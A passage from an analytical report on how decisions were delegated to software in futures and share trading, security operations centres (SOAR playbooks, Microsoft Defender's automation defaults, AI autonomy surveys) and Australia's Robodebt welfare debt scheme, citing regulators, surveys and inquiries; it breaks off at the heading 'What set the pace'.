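The other exception is the E-mini NASDAQ 100, a contract on an index dominated by technology companies. Its automated share fell from 77.1% to 74.0%, the only fall among the 19 contracts that Haynes and Roberts examined individually. Automated volume still rose by about 26%, because total volume grew from 134 million to 176 million contracts. Manual volume rose by about 50%, with most of the increase coming from small traders. The shift took place in the first half of 2017, and Haynes and Roberts do not explain it. The figures suggest that more people began trading technology shares by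 hand, rather than that automated firms pulled back.

### Why speed led to delegation

A firm that quotes prices continuously risks its quotes going out of date. Suppose it offers 1,000 shares at $50.01 and news then raises their value to $50.05. If the person setting the quotes needs half a second to react, a faster trader can buy all 1,000 shares before the firm withdraws the offer, and the firm loses $40. This can happen many times a day. The firm can cover the losses by quoting less attractive prices and getting less business, or it can let software change the quotes.

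Each firm that automates makes it riskier for the others to keep quoting prices manually. Exchanges added to the pressure to automate by speeding up their own systems and renting traders space beside them for their computers. By 2015, as the CFTC noted, the two largest futures exchange operators had advertised for years that they could accept an order and send back a reply in less than a millisecond. No person can approve an order in that time, so although a firm can have people set the rules and watch the totals, nobody supervises individual orders.

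Machines dominate the fastest trading in Haynes and Roberts' data. About 95% by volume of the waiting E-mini S&P 500 orders that were matched within a tenth of a second were automated. Automated purchases and sales that cancelled out within a minute made up roughly 65% of all trading by large accounts. Much of this activity is new, not work that machines took over from people, since no pit trader could have bought and sold at that pace.

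The share also depends on whether one counts trades or messages, meaning all the orders, changes and cancellations that traders send. In the first quarter of 2010, CME Group attributed 35% of crude oil volume to algorithms but 71% of the messages. Software can revise a quote hundreds of times without trading. Messages could therefore multiply while the automated share of trading stayed the same, which is a problem for stock market research that uses message traffic as a proxy for algorithmic trading.

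### From order delivery to high-frequency trading in shares

American stock exchanges automated the delivery of orders long before investors automated the decisions behind them. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange introduced Designated Order Turnaround, which sent small orders electronically to the specialist, the person who ran trading in a particular stock. The specialist still processed them by hand. By the 1980s, investors were using the system's successor to send orders for dozens of stocks at once, though people commonly decided when to send them.

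Two rule changes then made manual trading less attractive. In 2001 the exchanges finished replacing fractions with decimal prices, which cut the smallest price step for most stocks from 6.25 cents to 1 cent. Dealers earned less on each trade, and fewer shares were on offer at any one price, so investors had more reason to split large orders.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Regulation NMS in 2005, and its main trading rules took effect in 2007. These rules generally prevent one market from filling an order at a worse price than another market is displaying, but only if a computer can trade at the better price immediately. Other markets could therefore ignore quotes that the New York Stock Exchange's specialists had to respond to themselves. This put the specialists at a disadvantage, and the exchange automated most of its trading.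 The SEC reported in 2010 that the average time to fill a small order there had dropped from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. The exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25% over the same period.

The best-known figures for share trading since then measure high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of algorithmic trading. It has no legal definition, but the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* quotes a working one from a CFTC advisory group: algorithms that make decisions or handle orders "for each individual transaction without human direction", combined with very fast connections and large numbers of messages.

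| Source | Market | Estimated high-frequency share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| TABB Group | US shares, 2009 | 61% |
| SEC, summarising others' estimates in 2010 | US shares | 50% or more |
| TABB Group | US shares, 2012 | 51% |
| Congressional Research Service, 2016 | US shares | About 55% |
| Congressional Research Service, 2016 | European shares | About 40% |

Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of the American stock market are much weaker evidence than the futures data. Someone first has to decide which firms count as high-frequency traders, and that decision alone may explain a difference of a few percentage points between two estimates. The estimates also leave out most ordinary investors' algorithms, such as one that buys 100,000 shares over a day, so the automated share of trading in American stocks must have been higher than 55%. For futures, the Congressional Research Service's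 summary mistakenly says that high-frequency trading has grown to about 80% of currency futures volume. The CFTC figure behind this covers all automated systems, fast or slow.

### Slower markets

Automated trading depends on an electronic market. CME's electronic futures platform dates from 1992, and by 2014 more than 95% of trading on the exchanges was electronic. Crude oil moved later, in 2006, according to research listed by the CFTC. The delay may help explain why algorithms accounted for only 35% of crude oil volume in early 2010. Coal and electricity futures were still almost entirely non-electronic in 2016–18, and their automated share was zero. Even on the electronic platform, automated trading accounted for only 23% of dairy volume and 25.5% of lumber and pulp volume.

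Some farmers and ranchers objected to automated trading because they thought it undermined the futures market's usefulness. Markets Media speculated in 2017 that Congress could respond as it had in 1958, when it banned onion futures after two traders had cornered the market. No such ban followed. The automated share of livestock futures trading had already risen to 45.8% in 2014–16, and it reached 59.5% in the next two years.

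Corporate bonds are harder to automate than shares. One company may have dozens of different bonds, many of which do not trade on a given day, so software often has no current price to work from. Investors usually ask several dealers for quotes instead. An investor who does this on an electronic platform has adopted the technology, but delegates the decision only if software also accepts the best quote. Some platforms offer this, mainly for small, routine trades. Figures for electronic bond trading therefore overstate how much investors have delegated. In a similar case, the CFTC left the trading platforms for swaps, which are privately negotiated contracts, out of its 2015 proposal because it considered neither order entry nor execution there automated enough to need the new safeguards.

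The Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2020 that execution algorithms, which split up large orders, handled 10 to 20% of currency trading for immediate delivery. The figure of more than 80% for currency futures is broader because it also includes algorithms that quote prices and choose trades. The markets also differ. Futures contracts are standardised and trade on a central exchange, while much of the wider currency market consists of banks quoting prices to individual customers. A company exchanging a modest sum can accept its bank's quote and doesn't need an algorithm to split up the order.

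### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 600 points within minutes, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Proposes Regulation AT on Automated Trading*. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC published a joint account that September.

At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its algorithm to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had earlier made a sale of similar size using both manual trading and several algorithms, which took more than five hours.

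The volume target was dangerous because volume is a poor measure of how many real buyers there are. If other traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If panic raises volume to 100,000, the algorithm sells 9,000, even though the price is dropping. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts early on, then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

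At 2:45:28, CME's systems automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. Trading in individual shares was still disrupted because many firms' software had stopped quoting when prices moved too far, so orders matched absurd bids and offers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

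Investigators have disagreed about how much blame the mutual fund's order deserves. CME objected that the order made up only a small part of the volume during the fall. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from a house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders while intending to cancel them. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders. Neither point justifies the decision to sell without a price limit. In the invented example, the manager's limit of $50.50 stopped the algorithm automatically and returned the decision to a person. The mutual fund company had kept the right to set a limit but did not use it.

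### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest dealers in American shares. On 1 August 2012, a coding error in its software cost the firm $460 million in 45 minutes, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*.

According to the SEC's later order against Knight, when the company updated its order-routing program, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still had an old function, and the update reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function was supposed to stop sending small orders once a customer's large order was complete. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted completed orders, so the function never stopped. While handling 212 customer orders, the server made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with several billion dollars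 of shares it did not want.

Knight's staff were present throughout. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but not what it was. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to those too. The account where the shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it.

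Knight's staff could not take over millions of orders by hand the way an airline pilot can take over from the autopilot. They had also not planned how to shut the system down quickly, so watching it was of little use. Knight survived only with emergency money from investors, and in 2013 it merged with one of them, Getco, a high-speed trading firm.

### Trading pauses and automatic limits

Regulators mostly responded with more automation. In June 2010 the stock exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013 they replaced this rule with price bands. For most large stocks, the exchanges block trades more than 5% away from the average price of the last five minutes, with wider bands near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

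A trading pause gives people time to decide whether a price makes sense, so it returns some decisions to them, but only in an emergency and for a few minutes. Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, when the Dow fell by more than 1,000 points in early trading, the exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. Many of the funds hold baskets of shares, and traders found it hard to price them while some of those shares were not trading.

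The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that reject orders before they reach the exchange if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Previously, some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any such check. The rule was in force when Knight failed, and Knight became the first company the SEC penalised under it, paying $12 million in 2013. A working limit on the firm's total position would have reduced the loss, even if nobody had understood the fault.

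These limits still let software act without approval. People decide in advance how much it may lose or how far a price may move, and other software enforces those limits. This suits fast trading because the check takes far less than a second. However, the limits only work if someone sets them sensibly and connects them to the system.

The CFTC took longer and ended up with a lighter rule. Its 2015 proposal would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges to have controls on automated orders, and required some unregistered firms to register. It applied the same requirements to fast and slow algorithms. The agency abandoned the proposal in July 2020 with *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). The replacement, *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), set three general principles for exchanges, which must adopt rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions.

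One commissioner objected that the new rule was "codifying the status quo" after a decade of evidence about what could go wrong (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*). But exchanges and brokers had introduced many controls of their own by then, so futures trading had some limits even without a detailed rule.

### Whether automation fell afterwards

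CME Group's figures for five contracts cover the first quarter of 2010, just before the flash crash. Haynes and Roberts give shares for the same contracts several years later.

| Contract | Early 2010 | 2014–16 | 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini S&P 500 | 51.7% | 70.3% | 72.9% |
| Euro | 69.3% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Eurodollar (an interest rate) | 51.3% | 66.3% | 70.3% |
| 10-year Treasury note | 49.9% | 67.9% | 72.7% |
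| Crude oil | 35.3% | 60.4% | 69.4% |

The automated share of trading rose in all five contracts, including the one at the centre of the crash. The two sources may count automated trading differently. In 2010 CME Group did not treat traders as automated if they mainly entered orders by hand but used software for spreads. This difference would have to account for 11 to 25 percentage points to hide a fall, which seems far too much. The figures for these contracts skip from early 2010 to late 2014, so they cannot rule out a dip in the months just after the crash.

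Automated trading may have declined over some shorter periods. Haynes and Roberts found that trades with machines on both sides became less common in E-mini S&P 500 and crude oil futures during 2016–18, although the two-year averages were still higher than before. The decline came at least six years after the flash crash and four after Knight's loss, so neither is a likely cause.

TABB Group's estimate of the high-frequency share of American stock trading also fell by ten percentage points between 2009 and 2012. The timing is more consistent with a reaction to the crash, but competition is a simpler explanation. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2016 academic study that attributes falling profits from high-frequency trading to competition among algorithms and to human traders who had learned to cope with them. When fast firms trade less, slower algorithms can handle much of the volume,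 so the drop does not show that investors went back to placing orders by hand.

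## Automated response in computer security teams

Attackers on a computer network can also move faster than the people defending it, though usually in minutes rather than the milliseconds that matter on a futures exchange. *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender* describes a typical attack in which the intruder encrypted hundreds of devices within minutes. Software that can disconnect an infected computer without human approval has been on sale since about 2014. Most security teams in recent surveys have such software, but most still want a person to approve any action that could stop a colleague from working.

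A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computers for intrusions and responds to them. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), by the SANS Institute, a company that trains security staff, found that a typical SOC has about ten full-time staff and that 79% operate around the clock. Ten people working 40 hours a week can keep only two or three on duty at any moment. Staff spend much of their time on alerts, which are warnings from monitoring software about suspicious activity. The median organization receives roughly 100 a day, according to *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), which is based on a survey for a security vendor.

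Two kinds of software help with this work. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects activity records from across the network in one place, as the Australian government's guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) tool then runs playbooks, each a written sequence of steps for handling a particular kind of alert. Because a SOAR tool connects to the organization's other security products, it can have the email system delete a message or the firewall block an address.

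### A phishing playbook, step by step

Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Checking the suspicious emails that employees report is a natural job for a playbook, because analysts repeat the same steps dozens to hundreds of times a day, according to Lawson and Shoard (2023), in *Market Guide for Security Orchestration, Automation and Response Solutions*, a report from the research firm Gartner. An invented but ordinary playbook might look like this:

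| Step | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens a case and extracts the sender, links and attachments | Software |
| 2 | Checks them against lists of known threats and opens attachments on an isolated test machine | Software |
| 3 | Rates the email harmless, malicious or unclear | Software, but unclear emails go to an analyst |
| 4 | If the email is harmless, closes the case and tells the employee | Software |
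| 5 | If it is malicious, deletes copies from other inboxes and blocks the sender | Usually software |
| 6 | Searches the records for anyone who followed the link or opened the file | Software |
| 7 | Disables the account of anyone who may have given away a password | Analyst approves |
| 8 | Isolates any machine that may be infected by cutting it off from the network | Analyst approves |

Teams usually put the approvals at steps 7 and 8. If the software wrongly deletes an email, someone can restore it, and the recipient may never notice. If it wrongly disables an account, an employee can't work, and if it isolates the wrong machine, it may take down a service that customers use.

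Suppose employees report 100 emails. The playbook closes 75 as harmless, deletes 12 malicious ones that nobody had opened, and passes 10 unclear ones to an analyst. In the other three cases, it waits for approval to disable an account or isolate a machine. The team has delegated 87% of its decisions about reported emails but none of its decisions about disabling accounts or isolating machines. The team could truthfully say in a survey that it has partly automated its response.

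### What the SANS surveys measured

The best series on this question comes from Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use SOAR tools to respond to threats | 61% | 62% |
| Have partly automated their response | 64% | 66% |
| Have fully automated their response | 16% | 13% |
| Typically respond to a confirmed threat within seconds | 8% | 3% |
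| Within minutes | 41% | 40% |
| Within hours | 33% | 38% |

Another 15% of organizations, mostly smaller ones, had not automated their response at all in 2025. Full automation was most common in large enterprises, at 24% or more.

Lemon attributes the fall in full automation from 16% to 13% to caution about false alarms and disruption, but the difference may be due to chance. The 51 respondents from banking and finance made up 17% of the survey, so it had about 300 respondents in total. If the 2024 survey was about as large, chance could move this figure by five or six percentage points from one year to the next. The growth in SOAR use is just as uncertain. A rise from 61% to 62% in a year would mean a 10-to-90 time of about a century, but the data are consistent with anything from a 10-to-90 time of about 12 years to a decline in use.

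"Fully" is also hard to interpret because the survey asked whether organizations had "integrated automated response mechanisms" in their operations. A team that had connected every tool but still approved every isolation could reasonably answer "yes, fully". The response times suggest that some did. Only 3% of respondents typically contained a threat within seconds of detecting it, although automated investigations can themselves take minutes. The fall in that figure from 8% is harder to attribute to chance. Lemon thinks incidents have become more complex and teams check more carefully before they act.

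SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024) found that phishing response was the most commonly automated process, at 52% of organizations, followed by vulnerability management (43%) and data enrichment (42%). Data enrichment means gathering background information about an alert, and automating it can save analysts a lot of time without delegating any decision about how to respond.

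Ambitions were much higher, with about 45% of respondents aiming to automate at least half of their incident response and another 35% aiming for at least three quarters. When asked what was hardest about SOAR, 68% named the engineering effort needed to set up and maintain the automation, 48% named software costs, and 40% named immature or poorly defined processes. Only 29% gave lack of management support as a reason for not automating, so managers do not seem to have been the main obstacle in most of these organizations.

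### From product category to built-in feature

Gartner introduced the acronym SOAR around 2015, when it stood for "security operations, analytics and reporting". By 2017 it had come to mean "security orchestration, automation and response". The idea appealed to security managers because analysts, as Howard recalls in *SOAR*, were processing alerts by hand and could not keep up.

Organizations adopted SOAR more slowly than Gartner expected. In 2017 Gartner estimated that less than 1% of organizations with five or more security professionals used it, and forecast 15% by 2020, according to the vendor Swimlane. IBM reported that in 2019 Gartner put the share at less than 5% of organizations with more than five security staff, and forecast 30% by the end of 2022. The share would have had to more than triple in about a year to meet the first forecast.

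According to *SOAR*, another Gartner report (Schmidt, 2024), most organizations were still not running a dedicated tool for this purpose in April 2024. The higher figure in that year's SANS survey, 61%, comes mostly from people who work in security, many of them at banks and technology companies, and some of them may count SOAR features inside a larger product. Schmidt counted only dedicated tools, across a broader range of organizations.

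*The future of SOAR (Is there one?)* (Chesla, 2020) described how those larger products were already absorbing SOAR. Fortinet bought CyberSponse that year, Sumo Logic bought DFLabs in 2021, and Google bought Siemplify in January 2022. Chesla also pointed out that small teams need automation most but cannot maintain a SOAR tool.

In 2024 Gartner rated SOAR "obsolete before plateau", meaning that it expected the technology to be replaced before it matured. Gartner complained that SOAR needed continual development and that clients struggled to justify the expense, according to Lumifi Cyber's *What is the Gartner Magic Quadrant for SOAR*. By July 2026 SOAR was no longer a standalone product category, according to D3 Security's *Is SOAR Obsolete?* (2024, since revised). D3 has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a replacement, but Palo Alto Networks has named a successor to its SOAR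 product and Google no longer sells Siemplify separately.

The same automated actions moved into other products, so the number of organizations with a SOAR tool could fall while the number of automated responses rises. A fall in that number would not mean that security teams had gone back to making these decisions themselves.

### Why teams kept the approval step

False alarms are the most common complaint. In Lemon's survey, 73% of respondents named them as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. About 62% said more than 40% of their detections were false, including 20% who put the share above 80%.

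Whether a team can tolerate false alarms depends on what the software does about them. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, D the damage done while the team waits for an analyst, and W the cost of isolating a machine by mistake. Assuming that the analyst always decides correctly, automatic isolation is worth it if

pD > (1 − p)W, or p > W/(W + D)

Suppose isolating an employee's laptop by mistake costs $200 and leaving an attacker on it until an analyst responds costs $1,000. Automatic isolation then saves money on average if more than 17% of alerts are real. For a server that takes customers' payments, a mistake might cost $50,000 and the delay $10,000, so more than 83% of alerts would have to be real. If 40% of alerts are real, the team should let software isolate laptops but not payment servers.

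Automation can also multiply mistakes. Lawson and Shoard warn that it has "the potential to break lots of things, very quickly". A badly written playbook can disconnect every machine that triggers the same alert, while an analyst who misreads one alert disconnects only one. According to government guidance quoted in ContraForce's *How MSSPs Can Implement the New CISA Guidance for SIEM and SOAR*, a key technical challenge is keeping a SOAR tool from acting against regular network activity or getting in the way of human responders.

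Playbooks also need upkeep. About 59% of organizations in the SANS automation survey used more than ten security tools. When a vendor changes how its product accepts commands, playbooks that rely on it can stop working, and D3 says teams often found out during an incident. According to D3, playbook libraries levelled off at a few dozen scenarios because engineers were busy repairing existing playbooks. Lawson and Shoard similarly found that buyers automated relatively few kinds of task. Any alert without a playbook went to a person, however much the team trusted its software.

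Schmidt adds that automating a whole workflow is more likely to fail than automating single tasks. A team that follows this advice automates the lookups and the deletions separately and has a person connect them, so that person stays in charge of the outcome.

### Spam filters and antivirus software

In some areas of security, software makes almost all the decisions. A spam filter moves messages to the junk folder automatically, and hardly anyone would want to approve each one. Antivirus software on laptops and servers, which the industry calls endpoints, normally blocks a file it identifies as malicious before the user can open it. Microsoft reported that in a 2022 test its endpoint software blocked every stage of the attacks without needing the user's consent.

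Security teams have little alternative to automation because they face so many decisions. Microsoft (2026) says it blocks 1.6 million attempts to create fake accounts every hour. At ten seconds per attempt, judging them by hand would require more than 4,400 people working at all times. As with high-speed trading, many of these decisions were never made one by one by people.

These decisions also avoid the problems that limit the use of playbooks. A mistake usually affects one message or one file, and the user can often get it back. The vendor maintains the filter for all its customers, so a small team doesn't need its own engineers. The vendor learns from the mistakes of millions of users, while a company that writes its own playbook for isolating servers may run it only a few times a year.

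### Microsoft changes a default setting

Microsoft's endpoint security product, Defender for Endpoint, offered a way to see what happens when the vendor does the engineering and the customer only has to choose a setting. When the software raises an alert, it investigates the machine automatically and proposes a fix, such as removing a malicious file. The automation level determines what happens next. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes these options:

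| Level | What needs approval |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| Semi, core folders | Actions on files in system folders, such as the Windows directory |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Actions on files anywhere except temporary folders |
| Semi, all folders | Actions on any file |
| No automated response | No automated investigation runs |

The limit at the two middle levels depends on how much damage a mistake could do. For example, wrongly deleting a temporary file is unlikely to stop a computer from working.

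Microsoft's original default was to require approval for everything, but it made full automation the default for customers who joined on or after 16 August 2020. In January 2021 a Microsoft employee posting as israelcohen (2021), in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, announced that from 16 February the company would also switch existing customers who had signed up to try features early, unless they had already set automation levels for particular groups of devices. Customers could switch back. Microsoft said it had improved the software's accuracy and added a way to undo its actions since setting the original default.

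The announcement also said that customers with full automation had 40% more "high-confidence malware samples" removed than those with lower levels of automation. This figure predates the February change and was a reason for it. Part of the gap may come from teams not checking their queues, because an action that nobody approves within seven days lapses, which has the same effect as rejecting it.

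The comparison was not an experiment, so customers who chose full automation may have differed in other ways, such as having more computers or facing more attacks. The figure also leaves out legitimate files that the software removed by mistake, and such removals are the main risk of skipping approval.

In its later documentation, Microsoft calls full automation "reliable, efficient, and safe" and repeats the 40% figure, but doesn't give an error rate or say how many customers went back to requiring approval. The episode shows that a vendor can hand a whole class of decisions to automated systems for many customers at once by changing a default, as the makers of AI coding agents also can. We can't tell from it how customers would have chosen if Microsoft had asked them.

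Microsoft later automated more disruptive actions. Its "automatic attack disruption" feature contains ransomware and other attacks in progress, and the company later extended it to customers who use only Defender for Endpoint. When introducing the feature, Microsoft acknowledged that customers might hesitate because of the possible impact on their organizations. Microsoft tests new detection rules in a mode where they take no action before releasing them widely. Security teams can undo any automatic action and exempt particular accounts and devices.

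The feature now disrupts about 35,000 incidents a month, according to Cybersecurity News. Without the total number of incidents, we can't tell what share is delegated to it. The article also reports a "300% decrease" in the likelihood of successful encryption attacks, which is impossible, so its other figures may be unreliable. In 2026 Microsoft previewed another protection that is on by default and acts autonomously during an attack.

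### AI in security teams in 2026

Security teams have adopted AI much faster than they adopted SOAR. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that the share using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. If adoption levels off at 100%, that pace implies it takes about three and a half years to go from 10% to 90%, though this estimate rests on only two surveys.

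Much of this use is informal. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. An analyst who asks a chatbot to explain an alert would count towards the 79% but not the 36%. Kohgadai's survey, in which 40% of respondents said they run AI in their SOC, probably measured something closer to use in a defined workflow. It also found that 46% of the teams that had built their own AI tools had since scrapped or replaced them.

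Few teams let AI act alone. The most detailed figures come from a vendor's survey, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), with more than 1,500 respondents in 14 countries:

| Level of AI autonomy in the SOC | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Can act independently, including some fixes | 14% |
| Can act with human approval | 70% |
| Only recommends | 13% |
| Plays no role in decisions | 2% |
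| Not sure | 1% |

In the same survey, 67% said they used "agentic AI", meaning systems built to carry out tasks by themselves. Most of them evidently use it with the approval step on. Darktrace sells software that can respond to attacks automatically, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the subject. The 14% figure is a share of respondents, not of decisions.

The answers also varied by job, with 18% of chief information security officers saying their AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace thinks the executives overestimate what their organizations have deployed. Analysts may also be unaware of some automatic actions because those cases never reach them.

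Bromiley's figures for AI autonomy are lower still. Only 7% of the organizations using AI, or about 5% of all respondents, described their deployment as "fully autonomous", with very little oversight. Respondents chose from five answers to a question about how mature their deployment was, so some teams that let AI act alone may have chosen a different one.

In Darktrace's survey, 74% of respondents said they were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its outputs better, yet 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Errors may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of explanation. In Bromiley's survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier, and about two thirds said it had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. More respondents were confident in AI's decisions without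 human review when it classified threats (49%) than when it responded to incidents (37%) or had to confirm that a threat was real (30%). The phishing playbook also has software sort the emails and a person approve the disruptive steps.

Faster attacks could change this. In Bromiley's survey, 78% of organizations reported attacks in the past year that they had confirmed (45%) or suspected (33%) used AI. Crowley observes that attackers adapt in hours and security teams in years. In Lemon's survey, 53% of respondents named response time as a main challenge, up from 45% in 2024.

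A faster attack makes waiting for approval more expensive. If the delay on the payment server in the earlier example cost $60,000 instead of $10,000, automatic isolation would save money if more than 45% of alerts were real, down from 83%. With only 40% of alerts real, the team should still keep the approval step, but a modest improvement in alert accuracy would justify removing it.

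## Australia's automated welfare debts, a handover that was reversed

Australia's Department of Human Services removed the approval step from a decision whose mistakes affected people outside the department, whereas security teams mostly keep that step where a mistake would disrupt their own organization. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the department compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and demanded money back from those who seemed to have reported too little. It ran pilots in 2015 and moved to full scale in September 2016. In November 2019, facing defeat in court, the government abandoned the calculation at the centre of the scheme, and in 2020 it agreed to refund or cancel the debts.

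### How staff used to check

Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare payment service, based each fortnight's payment on the recipient's earnings in that fortnight, so recipients had to report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office held a yearly earnings total from each employer. Comparing the two sets of records produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government.

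Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so discrepancies that looked riskiest. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if those did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered the earnings for each fortnight and worked out whether the person had been overpaid. Officers could spread a yearly total evenly across the fortnights only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The department had automated the data matching, but staff still decided whether someone owed money.

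### Two changes in two years

In July 2015 officers stopped asking employers for records. They wrote to the recipient instead, and if the answer was missing or incomplete, they averaged the tax office's yearly figure. In 2016 software took over the letters, the averaging and the debt notices. People had 21 days to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If they did not respond to that letter or to a reminder, the software averaged the figure, calculated any debt and sent the bill. An officer normally saw a case only if the software could not accept the recipient's evidence.

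| Period | Who worked out the debt | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | An officer, from fortnightly pay records | About 20,000 a year |
| July 2015 to mid-2016 | An officer, averaging if there was no full answer | About 100,000 in total |
| From September 2016 | Software, averaging if there was no full answer | About 20,000 letters a week |

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which contains the overview of the public inquiry into the scheme, reports that the department was writing to as many people in a week as its officers had once investigated in a year. The department planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, 39 times the old annual number. Not every letter led to a debt, so these figures measure the speed of the reviews, not the speed at which debts were raised.

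By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. If officers handled few of these cases, the share of debt decisions about mismatched earnings that was delegated to the system rose from zero to roughly three quarters within five months. But only 8% of the 1.57 million people who received any kind of debt notice from the department in 2016 received it under the new system.

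The averaging rule came before the software. Once officers no longer had to contact employers, they handled five times as many cases, and the debts they calculated by hand from averaged income were as unreliable as the software's. Automation then multiplied the errors and removed the officers who might have noticed them. Glenn points out that everyone who responded in the interim phase had spoken to an officer who could listen to an explanation.

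### How averaging created debts

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses the job. They claim benefits for the next 13 fortnights and correctly report that they earned nothing. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the whole financial year, so the software divides that by 26 and calculates their income as A$1,000 every fortnight.

A simplified example with invented rules shows how this affects the payment. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings doesn't reduce it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

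| | Using real earnings | Using averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Correct benefit | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The scheme also added a 10% "recovery fee" in many cases, which would bring the bill to A$6,435 for someone who owed nothing.

A second person earns the same A$26,000 entirely while on benefits and hides it. Earnings of A$2,000 a fortnight would have reduced the benefit to zero, so this person owes 13 × A$500, or A$6,500. The software again assumes A$1,000 a fortnight and calculates an overpayment of A$5,850, the same amount as for the honest claimant.

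Averaging gives the right answer if a person's earnings are steady. It would also have worked for an honest claimant if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to give the financial year. "Ms H", a complainant in Glenn's investigation, left a job in November 2010 and claimed benefits after moving away. The tax record showed the job lasting all year, and the department billed her A$5,874.53, which it later reduced to zero. "Mr S", a casual security guard, went online and confirmed his yearly total because it was correct. The software averaged it and produced a debt of A$3,777.43, but he also turned out to owe nothing.

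Glenn objected that the 20% error rate critics often quoted was the share of people who owed nothing once they had explained the discrepancy, and that it had been about the same under the old process. That is a fair correction, but the figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of debts raised against people who never replied. The department told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts would be too high or too low. Yet the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that a department planning paper from December 2014 had recorded that averaging increased debts by about 13%.

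### The department's reasons

The department's staff could investigate only about one discrepancy in fifteen, so many overpayments probably went unrecovered. Glenn considered it "entirely reasonable and appropriate" to ask people to explain a discrepancy. The department expected the new process to reduce paperwork for recipients and employers.

Officials knew that some debts might be wrong. They reasoned that this risk already existed and that people could correct mistakes through reviews and appeals. The department would reassess a debt whenever someone supplied new information. Averaging was not new either, as Morrison (2026) emphasised in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*. Scott Morrison was the minister for social services when the department proposed the scheme, and later became prime minister.

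The 2015 pilot seemed encouraging too. About 70% of its reviews produced a debt, and only 2% of people appealed. But only 40% contacted the department after the first letter, so most did not use the safeguard meant to catch mistakes. Some had moved house since they last claimed benefits. The low appeal rate could mean that the debts were right, or that people did not understand them well enough to object.

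The arrangement resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts unless a human vetoes it in time. Here the veto belonged to the person receiving the bill, who might not know that the letter existed. Officers had averaged earnings before, but rarely, and often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their real income.

### What set the pace

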